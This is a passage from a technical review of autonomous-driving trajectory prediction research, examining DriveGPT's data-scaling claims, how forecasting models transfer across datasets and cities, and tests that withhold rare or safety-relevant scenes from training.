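The 26-million-parameter model also had an advantage unrelated to the variety of its data, which was more training. Every model in the closed experiments saw each of its training examples once, and the training software adjusted the model after each batch of 2,048. The model with 2.2 million examples therefore had about 1,100 adjustments, and the one with 120 million had about 59,000. The small-data model may have performed poorly partly because its training ended so early. Repeating the 2.2 million examples until the model stopped improving would have separated the effect of more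 data from the effect of more training, and would probably have narrowed the gap.

### The drives on real roads

Cruise went further than Waymo's study by running DriveGPT as the planner of a real car in traffic. The model received tracks and a map from the car's ordinary perception software. In the most detailed example, two double-parked vehicles block the lane as oncoming vehicles approach, and the car goes around the parked vehicles and returns to its lane. A video also shows an unprotected left turn, a construction zone, a lane change in heavy traffic and a cyclist who rides through without stopping.

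This is a closed-loop test, and the drives are good evidence that the model could run fast enough and handle such situations at least once. They can't establish a failure rate, because the researchers chose the examples and did not count attempts or interventions by safety drivers. The drives also did not test the larger models. The model on the road had 8 million parameters, less than a third as many as the one in the data comparison. Huang and colleagues report that their step-by-step decoder beat an older design that produces the whole path at once, but only in models with more than 8 million parameters.

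### The gain on WOMD

On the public benchmark, DriveGPT forecast the movements of other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers trained one version on WOMD alone and another on the 120 million closed segments first (pretraining) and then on WOMD (fine-tuning). The benchmark's server scored both versions on its hidden test set.

Pretraining on the closed data lowered minADE by 0.7%, or about 4 mm, from 0.5279 m to 0.5240 m. The miss rate fell from 0.1236 to 0.1202, which is about three fewer misses per thousand road users.

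The direction of the change is probably real. In a separate test on WOMD's validation set, the average error for vehicles was

- 0.6381 m with no pretraining
- 0.6368 m after pretraining on 40 million closed samples
- 0.6341 m after 80 million
- 0.6310 m after 120 million.

The error fell at each step, and the last 40 million samples reduced it more than the first 40 million did. Predictions for pedestrians and cyclists also improved, by about 1.5% for cyclists. More data was therefore still helping at 120 million samples, though at this rate, matching the gains Cruise saw on its own data would take an enormous dataset.

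Most of DriveGPT's lead on the benchmark did not depend on the closed data. The open-source model MTR, whose encoder the team borrowed, had a test minADE of 0.6050 m. DriveGPT trained only on WOMD had an error about 13% lower. DriveGPT still had a higher miss rate than MotionLM, which scored 0.1058 by combining the forecasts of up to eight copies of the model.

DriveGPT did worse than these rivals at judging which of its forecasts was most likely. The WOMD metric for this is soft mAP, a variant of average precision in which higher is better. In a preprint version of the paper, whose distance scores differ slightly from those above, DriveGPT scored 0.3244 without pretraining on the closed data and 0.3141 with it, compared with 0.4216 for MTR and 0.4507 for *MotionLM*. Pretraining therefore made the probabilities slightly worse in that version, even though it slightly improved the paths.

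Huang and colleagues attribute the low score to the way the model multiplies probabilities over many steps. If each probability is 2% too high, the product after 40 steps is more than twice what it should be (1.02⁴⁰ ≈ 2.2). They give more weight to the distance scores because, they argue, a forecaster should above all not miss the critical path. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a planner also needs usable probabilities.

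### Why the two gains are not comparable

The setups behind the 51% and 0.7% figures differ too much for a comparison to show that nearly all of the closed gain disappears on independent data.

| | Closed test | Public test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Plan the self-driving car's own path | Forecast other road users |
| Encoder | Cruise's own | MTR's, open source |
| Parameters | 26 million | 14 million |
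| Model with less data | 2.2 million closed samples, one pass | WOMD, 30 passes |
| Model with more data | 120 million closed samples, one pass | 120 million closed samples, one pass, then WOMD, 30 passes |
| Change in minADE | −51% | −0.7% |

The most important factor is probably how the model with less data was trained. In the public test, the researchers trained this model on WOMD for 30 passes before scoring it on WOMD, which left little for pretraining to add. In the closed test, they trained the corresponding model on a similar number of examples for just one pass. Fine-tuning may also overwrite some of what a model learned earlier, and the 14-million-parameter network may have been too small to hold everything useful in the closed data. The researchers chose that size because larger models brought no clear benefit on WOMD alone, but larger models might have helped after pretraining.

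Forecasting is also harder than planning. A careful human driver produces the self-driving car's own movements, and precise on-board instruments record them. Other road users are more varied, and the car's sensors detect them from a distance and sometimes only in part.

Finally, Huang and colleagues report large differences between the two datasets in the shapes of the paths, the noise in the tracks and the definitions of categories. They had to alter Cruise's map and track data to fit WOMD's format before pretraining. An example from one fleet is therefore less useful to a model for another fleet, which partly explains why the gain was small. It also means that the number of closed training examples is a poor guide to how much they would help elsewhere.

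The public test is also less independent than it looks, because both versions of DriveGPT trained on WOMD before being scored on it. This made it an in-distribution test. A stricter test would have scored the model on WOMD after its closed training, without fine-tuning, but the researchers report no such score. Their results support the first of the four claims, that one model beats another on given logs, separately for Cruise's data and for Waymo's. They do not show whether a model trained only on Cruise's logs would have done well on Waymo's.

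Even so, outsiders can rebuild the WOMD-only version from public data and an open-source encoder and study its mistakes, which the closed test does not allow. The researchers show two of the cases where DriveGPT did worst relative to MTR. In one, it misses a left turn, probably because of a lane boundary on the map, and in the other its forecast stops short because the map is incomplete. No comparable list of failures exists for the closed data.

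### How much more data would help

The researchers also estimated how far further data would reduce the loss. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the loss L and the number of training samples D:

log L = −0.102 log D + 2.663

At this slope, a tenfold increase in data would reduce the loss by about 21%. A 10% reduction would require the dataset to grow by a factor r, where r^−0.102 = 0.9, so r = (1/0.9)^(1/0.102) ≈ 2.8. A dataset of 120 million samples would therefore need about 220 million more, for a total of roughly 340 million.

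Huang and colleagues write that it would take 350 million *more*, or 470 million in total. Rounding in the slope changes the total by only a few million, so it can't explain the difference. They may have written "more" where they meant the total, but that wouldn't explain their estimate for a 20% reduction. They give 1.4 billion more samples, whereas the line gives a total of about 1.07 billion.

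More likely, they started from a different loss. The line gives a loss of 2.15 at 120 million samples, but both published estimates fit the line if the starting loss is about 2.08. The best model could well have reached 2.08, because the line runs through results from models of many sizes and the best of them should lie below it. An outsider can't confirm this without the underlying results or the data to repeat the experiment.

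The shape of the curve introduces a larger uncertainty. In a preprint version, the researchers also fit a line to perplexity, which is e^L and can be read as the number of equally likely actions the model is in effect choosing between. From that fit, they estimate that reaching a perplexity of 5 would require 600 million more samples. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to a loss of 1.61, which would require about 1.9 billion more samples according to the line fitted to the loss. Both lines follow the measured points closely and diverge only beyond them. Neither includes a floor below which the loss cannot fall, which Waymo's researchers needed to fit their own results. If Cruise's data had such a floor, both estimates would be too low.

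### What became of Cruise and its data

GM announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*). The DriveGPT preprint appeared nine days later. In February 2025 GM took full ownership of Cruise. It said it would build the technology into Super Cruise, its driver assistance system (GM, 2025). Cruise confirmed that about half of its workforce would leave (Hope, 2025, *Cruise Jobs Lost as General Motors Takes Complete Control*).

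Much of the knowledge behind the study seems to have survived. GM lists Cruise's software, intellectual property and simulation tools among the things it gained (Ali, 2025, *GM's path to full autonomy*). By June 2026 it had also rehired about 100 former Cruise employees, according to a report in The Information cited by The Next Web in *GM says its autonomous cars will eventually be capable of running as robotaxis too*.

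It is less clear what happened to the logs. Haq (2026), in *Building the driver of the future*, writes that GM has "learnings" from millions of driverless miles by Cruise, but the DriveGPT study used human driving. For its next system, GM relies on a new dataset of more than a million miles from 34 US states (GM, 2026). Harber (2026), in *Building trust in eyes-off driving at GM*, writes that the company now validates its software using customers' cars, development vehicles and simulation, and does not list Cruise's old recordings. GM presumably owns them, but it has not announced whether it kept the 120 million segments together, and it does not offer outsiders access in any of these accounts.

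GM's new programme is also a poor substitute for repeating the study. It aims to let drivers of privately owned cars look away from the road, starting on highways in 2028. *GM expands ‘eyes-off’ autonomous driving plans to pickups and SUVs* (Compton, 2026) reports that GM now plans to extend the feature to those vehicles. Cruise collected its data with different vehicles, mainly on dense city streets. A new scaling study on GM's current logs could show whether more data still helps, but it could not check the figures of 0.489 and 0.196.

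If GM still has the original results, it could clear up the main uncertainty without releasing any logs, by publishing the collision rate of the model trained on 2.2 million samples and the number of paths that rate was calculated from.

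## Training on one dataset and testing on another

Neither Waymo nor Cruise reported how a model trained only on its own logs performs on another fleet's logs. Researchers have run this kind of test on public datasets by training a model on one company's recordings, testing it on another's without further training, and comparing it with a model trained on the second company's data. The model trained on the first company's data usually does clearly worse. But the gap varies greatly, and part of it comes from how companies prepare their data rather than from how people drive.

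### Making the datasets uniform

A model trained on Argoverse 2 can't run on WOMD without changes, because it takes five seconds of history as input and WOMD provides about one. The two benchmarks also differ in forecast length, map detail and how the road users to predict are selected. Argoverse 2 scores predictions for one road user per scene, while WOMD scores up to eight and may include the self-driving car itself.

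Feng and colleagues built UniTraj, a set of open-source tools, to remove such differences. UniTraj first converts every dataset to the file format of ScenarioNet, a traffic simulation platform. The format stores each scene's map and labelled road users in one standard structure. ScenarioNet could already read WOMD, nuScenes and nuPlan, and the team added support for Argoverse 2. UniTraj then cuts every scene to eight seconds, redraws the lanes with evenly spaced points and places the target vehicle at the centre.

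| Setting | Argoverse 2 | WOMD | nuScenes | UniTraj experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History | 5 s | 1 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Forecast | 6 s | 8 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| Spacing of map points | 0.2 to 2 m | about 0.5 m | about 1 m | 0.5 m |
| Range of map | about 200 m | about 200 m | about 500 m | 100 m |

The common settings leave out three of the five seconds of history in Argoverse 2, as well as WOMD's heights and vehicle sizes, which the other datasets lack. Feng and colleagues also kept only vehicles as targets, so their results don't cover pedestrians or cyclists.

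The datasets still differ when the settings are uniform. Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations* that lane segments are longer in WOMD than in Argoverse 2. The tracks also contain different amounts of noise, and each company picked its scenes by its own rules. A model could fail on a second dataset for any of these reasons, even if drivers in both places behaved identically.

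### How much worse the imported models do

Feng and colleagues trained three models on each dataset and tested each trained model on every dataset. The table gives the results for MTR, the largest of the three, in brier-minFDE, where lower is better.

| Trained on | Vehicle tracks | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on WOMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
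| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| WOMD | 1.8 million | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2.0 million | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

MTR scored 2.08 on Argoverse 2 when trained on that dataset and 3.63 when trained on WOMD. The second score is 75% worse, even though WOMD supplied ten times as many tracks.

The figures should be compared down a column, where every model is tested on the same scenes. Along a row the test also changes, and an easier or harder test can hide or exaggerate the effect of unfamiliar data. For example, the WOMD-trained model's score was 46% worse on nuScenes (3.10) than on WOMD (2.13), but only 8% worse than the score of a model trained on nuScenes (2.86). The nuScenes-trained model's score was 4.52 worse on WOMD (7.38) than on nuScenes, and 5.25 worse than the WOMD-trained model's score on WOMD.

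Even comparisons within a column need some care, because the model trained and tested on the same dataset may be a weak standard. With only 32,000 tracks, nuScenes is too small to train MTR to its best performance. MTR scored 2.27 on nuScenes when trained on all three datasets, and the WOMD-trained version scored 37% worse than that.

Testing on another dataset can also change which model ranks best. Among models trained and tested on WOMD, AutoBot (1.5 million parameters) was the worst of three at 2.47, behind MTR (60.1 million) at 2.13 and Wayformer (16.5 million) at 2.10, where lower is better. When the same WOMD-trained models were tested on Argoverse 2, AutoBot was the best at 3.23, ahead of Wayformer at 3.60 and MTR at 3.63. AutoBot again came last among the models trained on Argoverse 2, so the reversal is not simply due to that dataset suiting AutoBot. A developer who could test only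 on WOMD could not have predicted the reversal.

*RetroMotion* (2025) reports that its newer model, trained on WOMD, has a brier-minFDE of 3.51 on Argoverse 2. That is better than MTR and Wayformer but worse than AutoBot, although the model missed fewer vehicles than AutoBot (31% against 40%).

### From one city to another

Some of these gaps may come from differences in labelling. To reduce that problem, Feng and colleagues also compared cities within nuPlan, where one company collected and labelled all the data. They trained AutoBot on 10,000 samples from each of three cities and again scored it by brier-minFDE.

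| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The Pittsburgh-trained model scored 2.4 in Pittsburgh and 3.5 in Singapore, where the local model scored 2.1. Feng and colleagues point out that Singapore drives on the left, and the Singapore-trained model had the worst average. But the side of the road can't explain all the differences, because the Boston-trained model was 71% worse than the local one in Pittsburgh, where traffic also keeps right, and 62% worse in Singapore. The Pittsburgh-trained model was only 23% worse than the local one in Boston. The experiment used one small model and little data, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the pattern.

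*CityGen* (2026) notes that the standard nuScenes split puts scenes from Boston and Singapore in both the training and test sets, so an ordinary nuScenes score does not reveal such gaps.

*A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* compared nine models on cities they had not trained on. The paper's own model, which includes a simple description of how cars steer, came first. After training on Pittsburgh alone, its error on nuScenes was 0.44 lower than the next best model's (2.86 against 3.30). After training on a tenth of WOMD, which covers six cities, its lead on nuPlan was 0.06. The paper gives no scores for locally trained models, so its results don't show how much accuracy any model lost by being trained elsewhere. The ranking does give a reason to distrust claims that a model generalizes. APE, which switches between a neural network and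 a simple rule, was designed for unfamiliar data but finished last in both tests, with errors of more than 8. It might have done better if its own developers had tuned it.

### Variety, size and local data

WOMD is much larger than the other two datasets, so size alone could explain why models trained on it transfer better than models trained on nuScenes. Feng and colleagues tested this by training a separate AutoBot model on 30,000 random samples from each dataset. The average error over the three test sets was 3.89 for the model trained on WOMD, 4.21 for Argoverse 2 and 4.91 for nuScenes. When each model's average excludes the test set from its own training dataset, the errors are 4.23, 4.87 and 5.68, in the same order.

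The researchers attribute the rest of WOMD's advantage to variety. Its share of turns is about twice that of the other two datasets. They also rated each track's difficulty by how far a simple extrapolation of the vehicle's past movement ended from its true position. About 24% of WOMD's tracks fell in the easiest group, compared with 42% for nuScenes and 46% for Argoverse 2.

The size of the training set also matters. Going from 30,000 WOMD samples to 1.8 million reduced AutoBot's error on Argoverse 2 from 4.04 to 3.23. But a model trained on only 30,000 samples from Argoverse 2 itself did better, with an error of 2.90. The same was true on nuScenes, where the error was 3.73 after training on WOMD and 3.38 after training on nuScenes. Some of this advantage will come from fitting one company's maps and labels, which would not help another company's car on the same streets.

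Training on several datasets helps most where the target dataset has few examples. When MTR was trained on all three datasets, its error on left turns in nuScenes fell from 4.85 to 2.82, while its error on stationary vehicles rose slightly. The extra data can also come from outside self-driving fleets. *DeepUrban* (2026) reports that adding drone recordings of a site in Munich to the nuScenes training data reduced errors by up to 44%.

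A study with a bolder title, *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026), offers weaker support for variety than it first appears to. Jaiswal trained models to predict the later part of a scene from the earlier part. The models did not forecast positions. They turned each part of the scene into a list of 512 numbers, and the surprise score was the average squared difference between the predicted list and the actual one. On Argoverse 2 validation scenes, the scores were

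- 0.273 after training on 63,000 scenes from nuPlan
- 0.228 after training on 63,000 scenes drawn from nuPlan and Argoverse 2 together
- 0.264 after training on 200,000 scenes from Argoverse 2.

The comparison between the two sets of 63,000 scenes does not isolate the effect of variety. The mixed set came at random from a pool of about 63,000 nuPlan scenes and 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenes, so roughly three quarters of it must have come from Argoverse 2, the dataset used for the test. That very likely improved its results. Jaiswal also counts nuPlan as one geography, though it covers four cities on two continents.

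The third figure suggests that mixed data can beat a larger amount of purely local data, but it comes from a single training run that became unstable, as Jaiswal acknowledges. The score is also hard to compare between models, because it is not in metres and each model learns its own way of turning scenes into lists of numbers. If one model's lists vary less from scene to scene, its surprise score will be lower even if it predicts traffic no better. UniTraj's control with 30,000 samples is better evidence that variety matters, because it measures errors in predicted positions on the road.

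### Why WOMD-trained models struggled on Argoverse 2

In the 2024 study, Yao and others trained models on Argoverse 2 and tested them on WOMD. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, trained the models on WOMD and tested them on Argoverse 2. All the models did poorly, although they had more than twice as many training samples as before. The researchers had expected them to transfer well because of WOMD's size and variety.

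The clearest case was EP-Q, the team's own small model, which describes paths and lanes as smooth curves. When the model was trained on Argoverse 2, its most likely forecast was off by an average of 1.16 m on Argoverse 2 and slightly less, 1.14 m, on WOMD. When it was trained on WOMD, the average error was 0.82 m on WOMD and about 1.46 m on Argoverse 2, or 78% higher.

The researchers suggest two explanations. The first is that they made WOMD too easy. To match Argoverse 2, they lengthened WOMD's history from 1.1 seconds to five, which left only 4.1 seconds of each scene to forecast. In a scene that Waymo had picked for a turn or an interaction, the vehicle might already have turned or reacted before the forecast began. The model would then learn mainly from what followed.

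They tested part of this idea by comparing each road user's movement with travel at constant speed and direction:

d = (distance moved forwards, distance moved sideways) / (starting speed × 4.1 s)

A car that starts at 10 m/s and continues straight at that speed covers 41 m, so d = (1, 0). If it brakes to a stop after 20.5 m, d = (0.5, 0). If it turns and ends up 25 m ahead and 15 m to the side, d is about (0.61, 0.37). The values of d in WOMD were less spread out with five seconds of history than with 1.1 seconds, so the forecasting task had become easier. This does not show that the easier task caused the failures on Argoverse 2.

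The other explanation is noise. WOMD's tracks are cleaner than Argoverse 2's, so a model trained on WOMD may be less accurate on Argoverse 2's jittery tracks, while a model trained on noisy tracks loses little accuracy on clean ones. Yao and colleagues don't choose between the two explanations and call for experiments with known levels of noise.

UniTraj's results suggest that the longer history can't be the whole explanation. Feng and colleagues gave their models only two seconds of history, which leaves much more of the interesting behaviour to forecast. But MTR trained on WOMD was still 75% worse on Argoverse 2 than MTR trained on Argoverse 2 itself.

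A simpler problem is that the researchers compared each model with its own score on the dataset it was trained on. Combining the figures from their two studies makes it possible to compare models on the same test set. The table gives minFDE in metres for six forecasts over 4.1 seconds. The Argoverse 2 results for WOMD-trained models are their WOMD scores plus the published increases.

| Model | Argoverse 2 test: local model | Argoverse 2 test: WOMD-trained | Gap | WOMD test: local model | WOMD test: Argoverse 2-trained | Gap |
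| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QCNet | 0.70 | 1.21 | 73% | 0.70 | 1.02 | 46% |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.79 | 1.37 | 73% | 0.83 | 1.54 | 85% |
| EP-F | 0.87 | 1.33 | 54% | 0.83 | 1.38 | 67% |
| EP-Q | 0.92 | 1.20 | 30% | 0.80 | 1.15 | 43% |

On this measure, three of the four models lost less when moving from WOMD to Argoverse 2 than in the other direction. The exception is QCNet, whose WOMD version received only the 50 nearest road users and 80 nearest map elements because of memory limits. The comparison is imperfect because the models trained on Argoverse 2 had learned to forecast six seconds and the others 4.1 seconds. Still, it removes most of the conflict with UniTraj. Models trained on WOMD do transfer poorly to Argoverse 2, with losses of 30% to 73% in this table, but there is little evidence that they transfer worse than models trained on the smaller dataset.

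In the 2024 study, QCNet's most likely forecast had a lower average error than EP-Q's on Argoverse 2 (0.90 m against 1.16 m) but a higher one on WOMD (1.32 m against 1.14 m), a reversal like the one seen with AutoBot. When Yao and colleagues added mirror images of the training scenes, the final error of EP-F's most likely forecast fell from 2.56 to 2.50 m on Argoverse 2 but rose from 3.45 to 3.53 m on WOMD, so a developer with only Argoverse 2 would have kept the change.

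### What this implies for a single fleet's score

An operator that tests on its own closed logs is in much the same position as a researcher who has only one of these datasets. Its score can be accurate for the roads and cars in the logs but misleading about other places. The public experiments can't show how misleading a particular operator's score would be.

The closest to a direct test comes from Bosch, the German car-parts supplier. *Beyond Features* (Demmler, Häringer and colleagues, 2025) converted 274 hours of Bosch recordings from Stuttgart and Sunnyvale, California, to the Argoverse 2 format, then trained QCNet on each dataset and tested it on both. On Argoverse 2, the Bosch-trained model had a brier-minFDE of 1.54, 26% worse than the Argoverse-trained model's 1.22. On Bosch's data, the Argoverse-trained model scored 1.99, 54% worse than the Bosch-trained model's 1.29. *Beyond Features*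 attributes the difference to the roundabouts and fast roads in the Bosch data, which include vehicles travelling at about 150 km/h, compared with a maximum of about 70 km/h in Argoverse 2. The Bosch-trained model's score on Bosch's data was therefore a fair but somewhat optimistic guide to its score on Argoverse 2.

Within the Bosch data, the model trained in Stuttgart scored 1.30 in Sunnyvale, slightly better than the 1.35 of the model trained there (lower is better). The model trained in Sunnyvale did far worse in Stuttgart, scoring 2.42 against the local model's 1.34. Bosch had more data from Stuttgart, with a better balance of town and country, and the researchers did not repeat the test with equal amounts of data from each place.

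The imported models in these studies range from 4% better than the local model (Stuttgart to Sunnyvale) to 246% worse (nuScenes to WOMD). A model from an operator such as Waymo could fall anywhere in that range or outside it. The size and spread of the operator's training data should narrow the gap, but the model could depend on the maps and tracks of a single vehicle platform in ways that more data from the same source would not correct.

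In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) propose a way to estimate the gap in advance. They trained a network on 24 datasets, from pedestrians in Cyprus to motorway traffic in Germany, to represent every scene as a point in a 32-dimensional space. Each dataset then becomes a cloud of points, which they approximate with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. They measure the distance between two clouds with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the test data contain many scenes of a kind rare in the training data.

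The distance depends on the direction. For two one-dimensional clouds with the same centre, where s is the spread of the test data and t the spread of the training data, it is

D = ln(t/s) + s²/(2t²) − 1/2

If the training data have a spread of 10 and the test data a spread of 1, the training data cover the test data and D is 1.8. Swapping the spreads raises D to 47, because the training data then leave most of the test data uncovered. For the real datasets, Westny and colleagues report a D of 358 for training on WOMD and testing on nuScenes, and 36,602 for the reverse. MTR's results in UniTraj follow the same pattern, with gaps of 8% and 246% respectively.

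The team then trained a small version of QCNet on each dataset and tested it on the other 23, making 552 pairs. Pairs with a larger distance tended to have larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect match in order). That is impressive, but the method predicts only the order of the errors, not their size in metres. Some of that order is also easy to predict, since a model trained on motorways would be expected to do poorly among pedestrians. The researchers also compared distances with raw errors, without subtracting the error of a local model, so fast traffic in a test set will tend to increase both the distance and the error. Average speed alone gave a correlation of 0.62. It is less clear how well the method separates one city fleet from another.

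Calculating the distance requires the logs, so an outsider can't do it for a closed fleet. The operator could, because the code is public. The network may also work on data it wasn't trained on, since it placed WOMD sensibly close to the first Argoverse dataset even when the researchers had left WOMD out of its training. The operator could then publish the distance between its collection and several public ones, which would reveal little about individual drives.

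### Does an operator need to generalise?

An operator can reply that its model does not need to work well everywhere. A robotaxi drives only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the company has approved it. If a service runs only in Pittsburgh, its passengers are not affected when its model fails in Singapore. On this view, the fleet's own logs are the right test data, because testing on someone else's data measures a skill the car will never use.

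The reply is a good one, and the experiments partly support it. In UniTraj, training on a small local sample worked better than training on a huge imported one, which suggests that recording local traffic before opening a service is a good way to prepare a model. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) cites work by Wayve, a British self-driving company, as evidence that large models can drive in new cities that resemble their training data. It adds that developers still have to collect local driving data where traffic patterns are distinctly different. An operator that chooses its cities and maps them first can avoid the worst gaps in these tables.

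Test results show how well a model performs in a company's operating domain only if the test scenes represent that domain. A company that approves its cars for night driving in rain needs enough rainy nights in its test set, and a single average over all its logs does not show whether it has them. In nuPlan, one company's cars covered both Pittsburgh and Boston, but a model trained in Boston did 71% worse in Pittsburgh than one trained there, a gap that an average over both cities would have hidden.

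When an operator enters a new city or starts driving on a new type of road, it relies on its model to generalise until the company has recorded enough local data. The streets it already covers also change, with new junctions, roadworks and vehicles such as electric scooters that were rare when it recorded its training data. New sensors alter the recorded tracks of road users even where the traffic stays the same.

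An operator that drives in several cities could measure how much worse its model predicts in a new city without releasing any logs. It would train one model with data from a given city and another without, using the same total amount of training data, and test both on separate recordings from that city. Repeating this for each city would show how far the fleet's usual score can be trusted at the next launch. Testing the current model on recordings made months after its training data would show how far the score can be trusted as conditions change over time. Publishing the results would give outsiders a figure for that specific operator, which no public dataset can provide.

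## Holding back the hard cases within one dataset

A developer with only one dataset can still build an out-of-distribution test by choosing which scenes to keep out of the training set. If the scenes are chosen at random, the test scenes resemble the training scenes and the errors hardly change. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) instead withheld three kinds of unusual scene, and the final error of the forecasts rose by 11% to 21% on average. Part of that rise comes from how they made the comparison, but an operator could use the method on closed data.

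### How an average hides failures

Suppose a model makes 950 easy forecasts with an error of 1 m and 50 hard ones with an error of 10 m. Its average error is 1.45 m. A new version has an error of 0.8 m on the easy forecasts and 13 m on the hard ones, so its average error is 1.41 m. The average improves slightly, even though the error on the hard cases is 30% larger.

Real datasets are similarly lopsided. Feng and colleagues found that straight paths make up 54% to 68% of the vehicle paths in WOMD, Argoverse 2 and nuScenes. When they trained MTR on nuScenes, its average brier-minFDE on that dataset was 2.86, close to its 2.58 on straight paths but far below its 8.13 on right-hand U-turns.

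The rarest situations barely affect a model's average error. When Waymo tried the search method behind *WOD-E2E* on 6.39 million miles of its own logs, the software picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving roughly 0.03% of the driving. If a model's error were ten times as large on those miles as elsewhere, its average over all the logs would rise by only 0.27%.

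Makansi, Çiçek and colleagues (2021), in *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors*, observed that critical situations are rarer and more complex than uncritical ones. Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles*, showed how this affects a comparison between models. They tagged the paths in WOMD by type of movement, such as straight, stopping or standing still, and by how long the car had been tracking the road user. They compared three models: a rule under which every road user keeps a constant velocity, a small neural network (an LSTM) that uses only the road user's own past, and MotionCNN, which had come third in Waymo's forecasting competition. The table gives the average error for vehicles in metres.

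| Model | Paths required in Waymo's competition | All other paths | Vehicles that stay still |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant velocity | 3.89 | 0.64 | 0 |
| LSTM | 2.03 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| MotionCNN | 1.48 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

MotionCNN was the best of the three on the competition's paths and the worst on all the others, even though it had six guesses per vehicle and the other two had one. This is because MotionCNN trained only on the competition's paths, which Waymo had picked for interesting behaviour and which make up about 7% of the dataset, while the LSTM trained on everything. Road users who stay still account for 53% of all paths but only about 0.1% of the competition's, so MotionCNN had hardly any examples of them. Testing only on the competition's difficult paths would therefore have missed its failure on easy ones.

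Sorting cases by type can also mislead. The constant-velocity rule had the lowest average error, 0.82 m, for vehicles that start from a standstill, even though it always predicts that a stationary vehicle will stay still. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues point out that its error stays low if the vehicle doesn't move for most of the eight seconds.

### From sorting scenes to withholding them

A breakdown by type shows which kinds of situation a model predicts badly after training on them. *ControlledShifts* is meant to show how a model performs on situations that were rare or absent in its training data. The procedure has four steps.

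1. A scoring function describes every scene by a number, or a list of numbers.
2. A splitting rule moves the scenes at one extreme into the test set.
3. The models train on most of the remaining scenes, and the developers keep some of these back for validation.
4. The developers compare the errors on the validation scenes, which resemble the training scenes, with the errors on the withheld ones.

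Every scene comes from the same dataset, so the format, sensors and labelling stay the same. The researchers used about 45,000 WOMD scenes, with 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing. They trained four transformer models: AutoBot, Wayformer, a smaller version of MTR, and SceneTransformer, which has 7.6 million parameters. A simple baseline network used only past movement, without the map or other road users.

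#### Background agents

The first test builds on *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022). Five people watched each 20-second segment and marked every road user who might influence the self-driving car. A road user counted as relevant if even one of the five marked them, yet on average only 13% of road users were relevant.

Roelofs and colleagues then deleted all the others, which should not change a forecast of the car's own path. The average error of one model, MultiPath++, rose by 5%, from 0.376 m to 0.395 m. But the error in a single scene rose or fell by an average of 0.141 m, which is 37.5% of the original average error. The error fell in 43% of scenes, and these decreases offset most of the increases in the others. One cause the researchers suspect is that the models partly infer where cars can drive from the presence of other vehicles instead of from the map.

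*ControlledShifts* withholds the 15% of scenes with the most background agents from training, then deletes those agents before testing, while the training scenes keep theirs. The test scenes therefore come from unusually crowded places but are unusually empty. Navarro and colleagues give no scores for the same scenes with the agents left in, so it is unclear how much the choice of scenes and the deletion each affected the results.

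#### Safety relevance

For the second test, the team adapted a scoring method by Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023), in *SafeShift*. The score combines measures of each road user's movement, such as speed and acceleration, with measures of conflict between pairs. One of these is the braking a vehicle needs to avoid hitting another one ahead:

required deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

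A car closing at 10 m/s on a vehicle 20 m ahead must brake at 2.5 m/s² to avoid hitting it, which is ordinary braking. If the gap is only 5 m, it must brake at 10 m/s², about the most that good brakes can deliver. *SafeShift* takes the worst value of each measure during the scene and computes a weighted sum.

The software also scores what would have happened if a driver had not been paying attention. It replaces one road user's recorded future with steady movement along the lane, recalculates the score, and keeps the higher score. A scene in which a driver brakes early for a cyclist can therefore count as risky, even though nothing went wrong. *ControlledShifts* rescores the scenes from the self-driving car's point of view and withholds the highest-scoring 15%.

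#### Road layout

For the third test, software turns each map into a network of connected points and groups similar networks into ten clusters. The rule withholds the clusters that stand apart most clearly from the rest. These are mainly long, straight roads with few crossings, so the withheld scenes are unusual but, if anything, simpler than the training scenes.

### What happened to the errors

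The table shows the percentage change from the validation scenes to the test scenes, averaged over the five models, including the baseline. The collision measure is the share of scenes in which a forecast path comes within 0.25 m of another road user's recorded path.

| Scenes in the test set | minFDE | minADE | Miss rate | Collision measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | +0.57% | +0.39% | +1.3% | −0.2% |
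| Most background agents, then deleted | +21% | +24% | +26% | −22% |
| Highest safety relevance | +11% | +14% | +2% | +26% |
| Unusual road layout | +13% | +13% | +9% | −5% |

The two kinds of metric can move in opposite directions because minFDE compares a forecast with the road user's own path, while the collision measure compares it with the paths of other road users. For example, a forecast that stops 10 m short on an empty road has a large error but no collision, and a forecast only half a metre too far to the left on a narrow street may collide with a cyclist. Collisions fell in the background-agent test because the researchers had deleted most of the road users that a bad forecast could hit.

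The baseline's results in the road-layout test fit the description of those scenes as simple. Its minFDE fell by 5%, while the other four models' errors rose by 8% to 37%. The baseline only extrapolates past movement, which is easy on a straight road. The other models had learned from busier layouts and did worse when those were missing.

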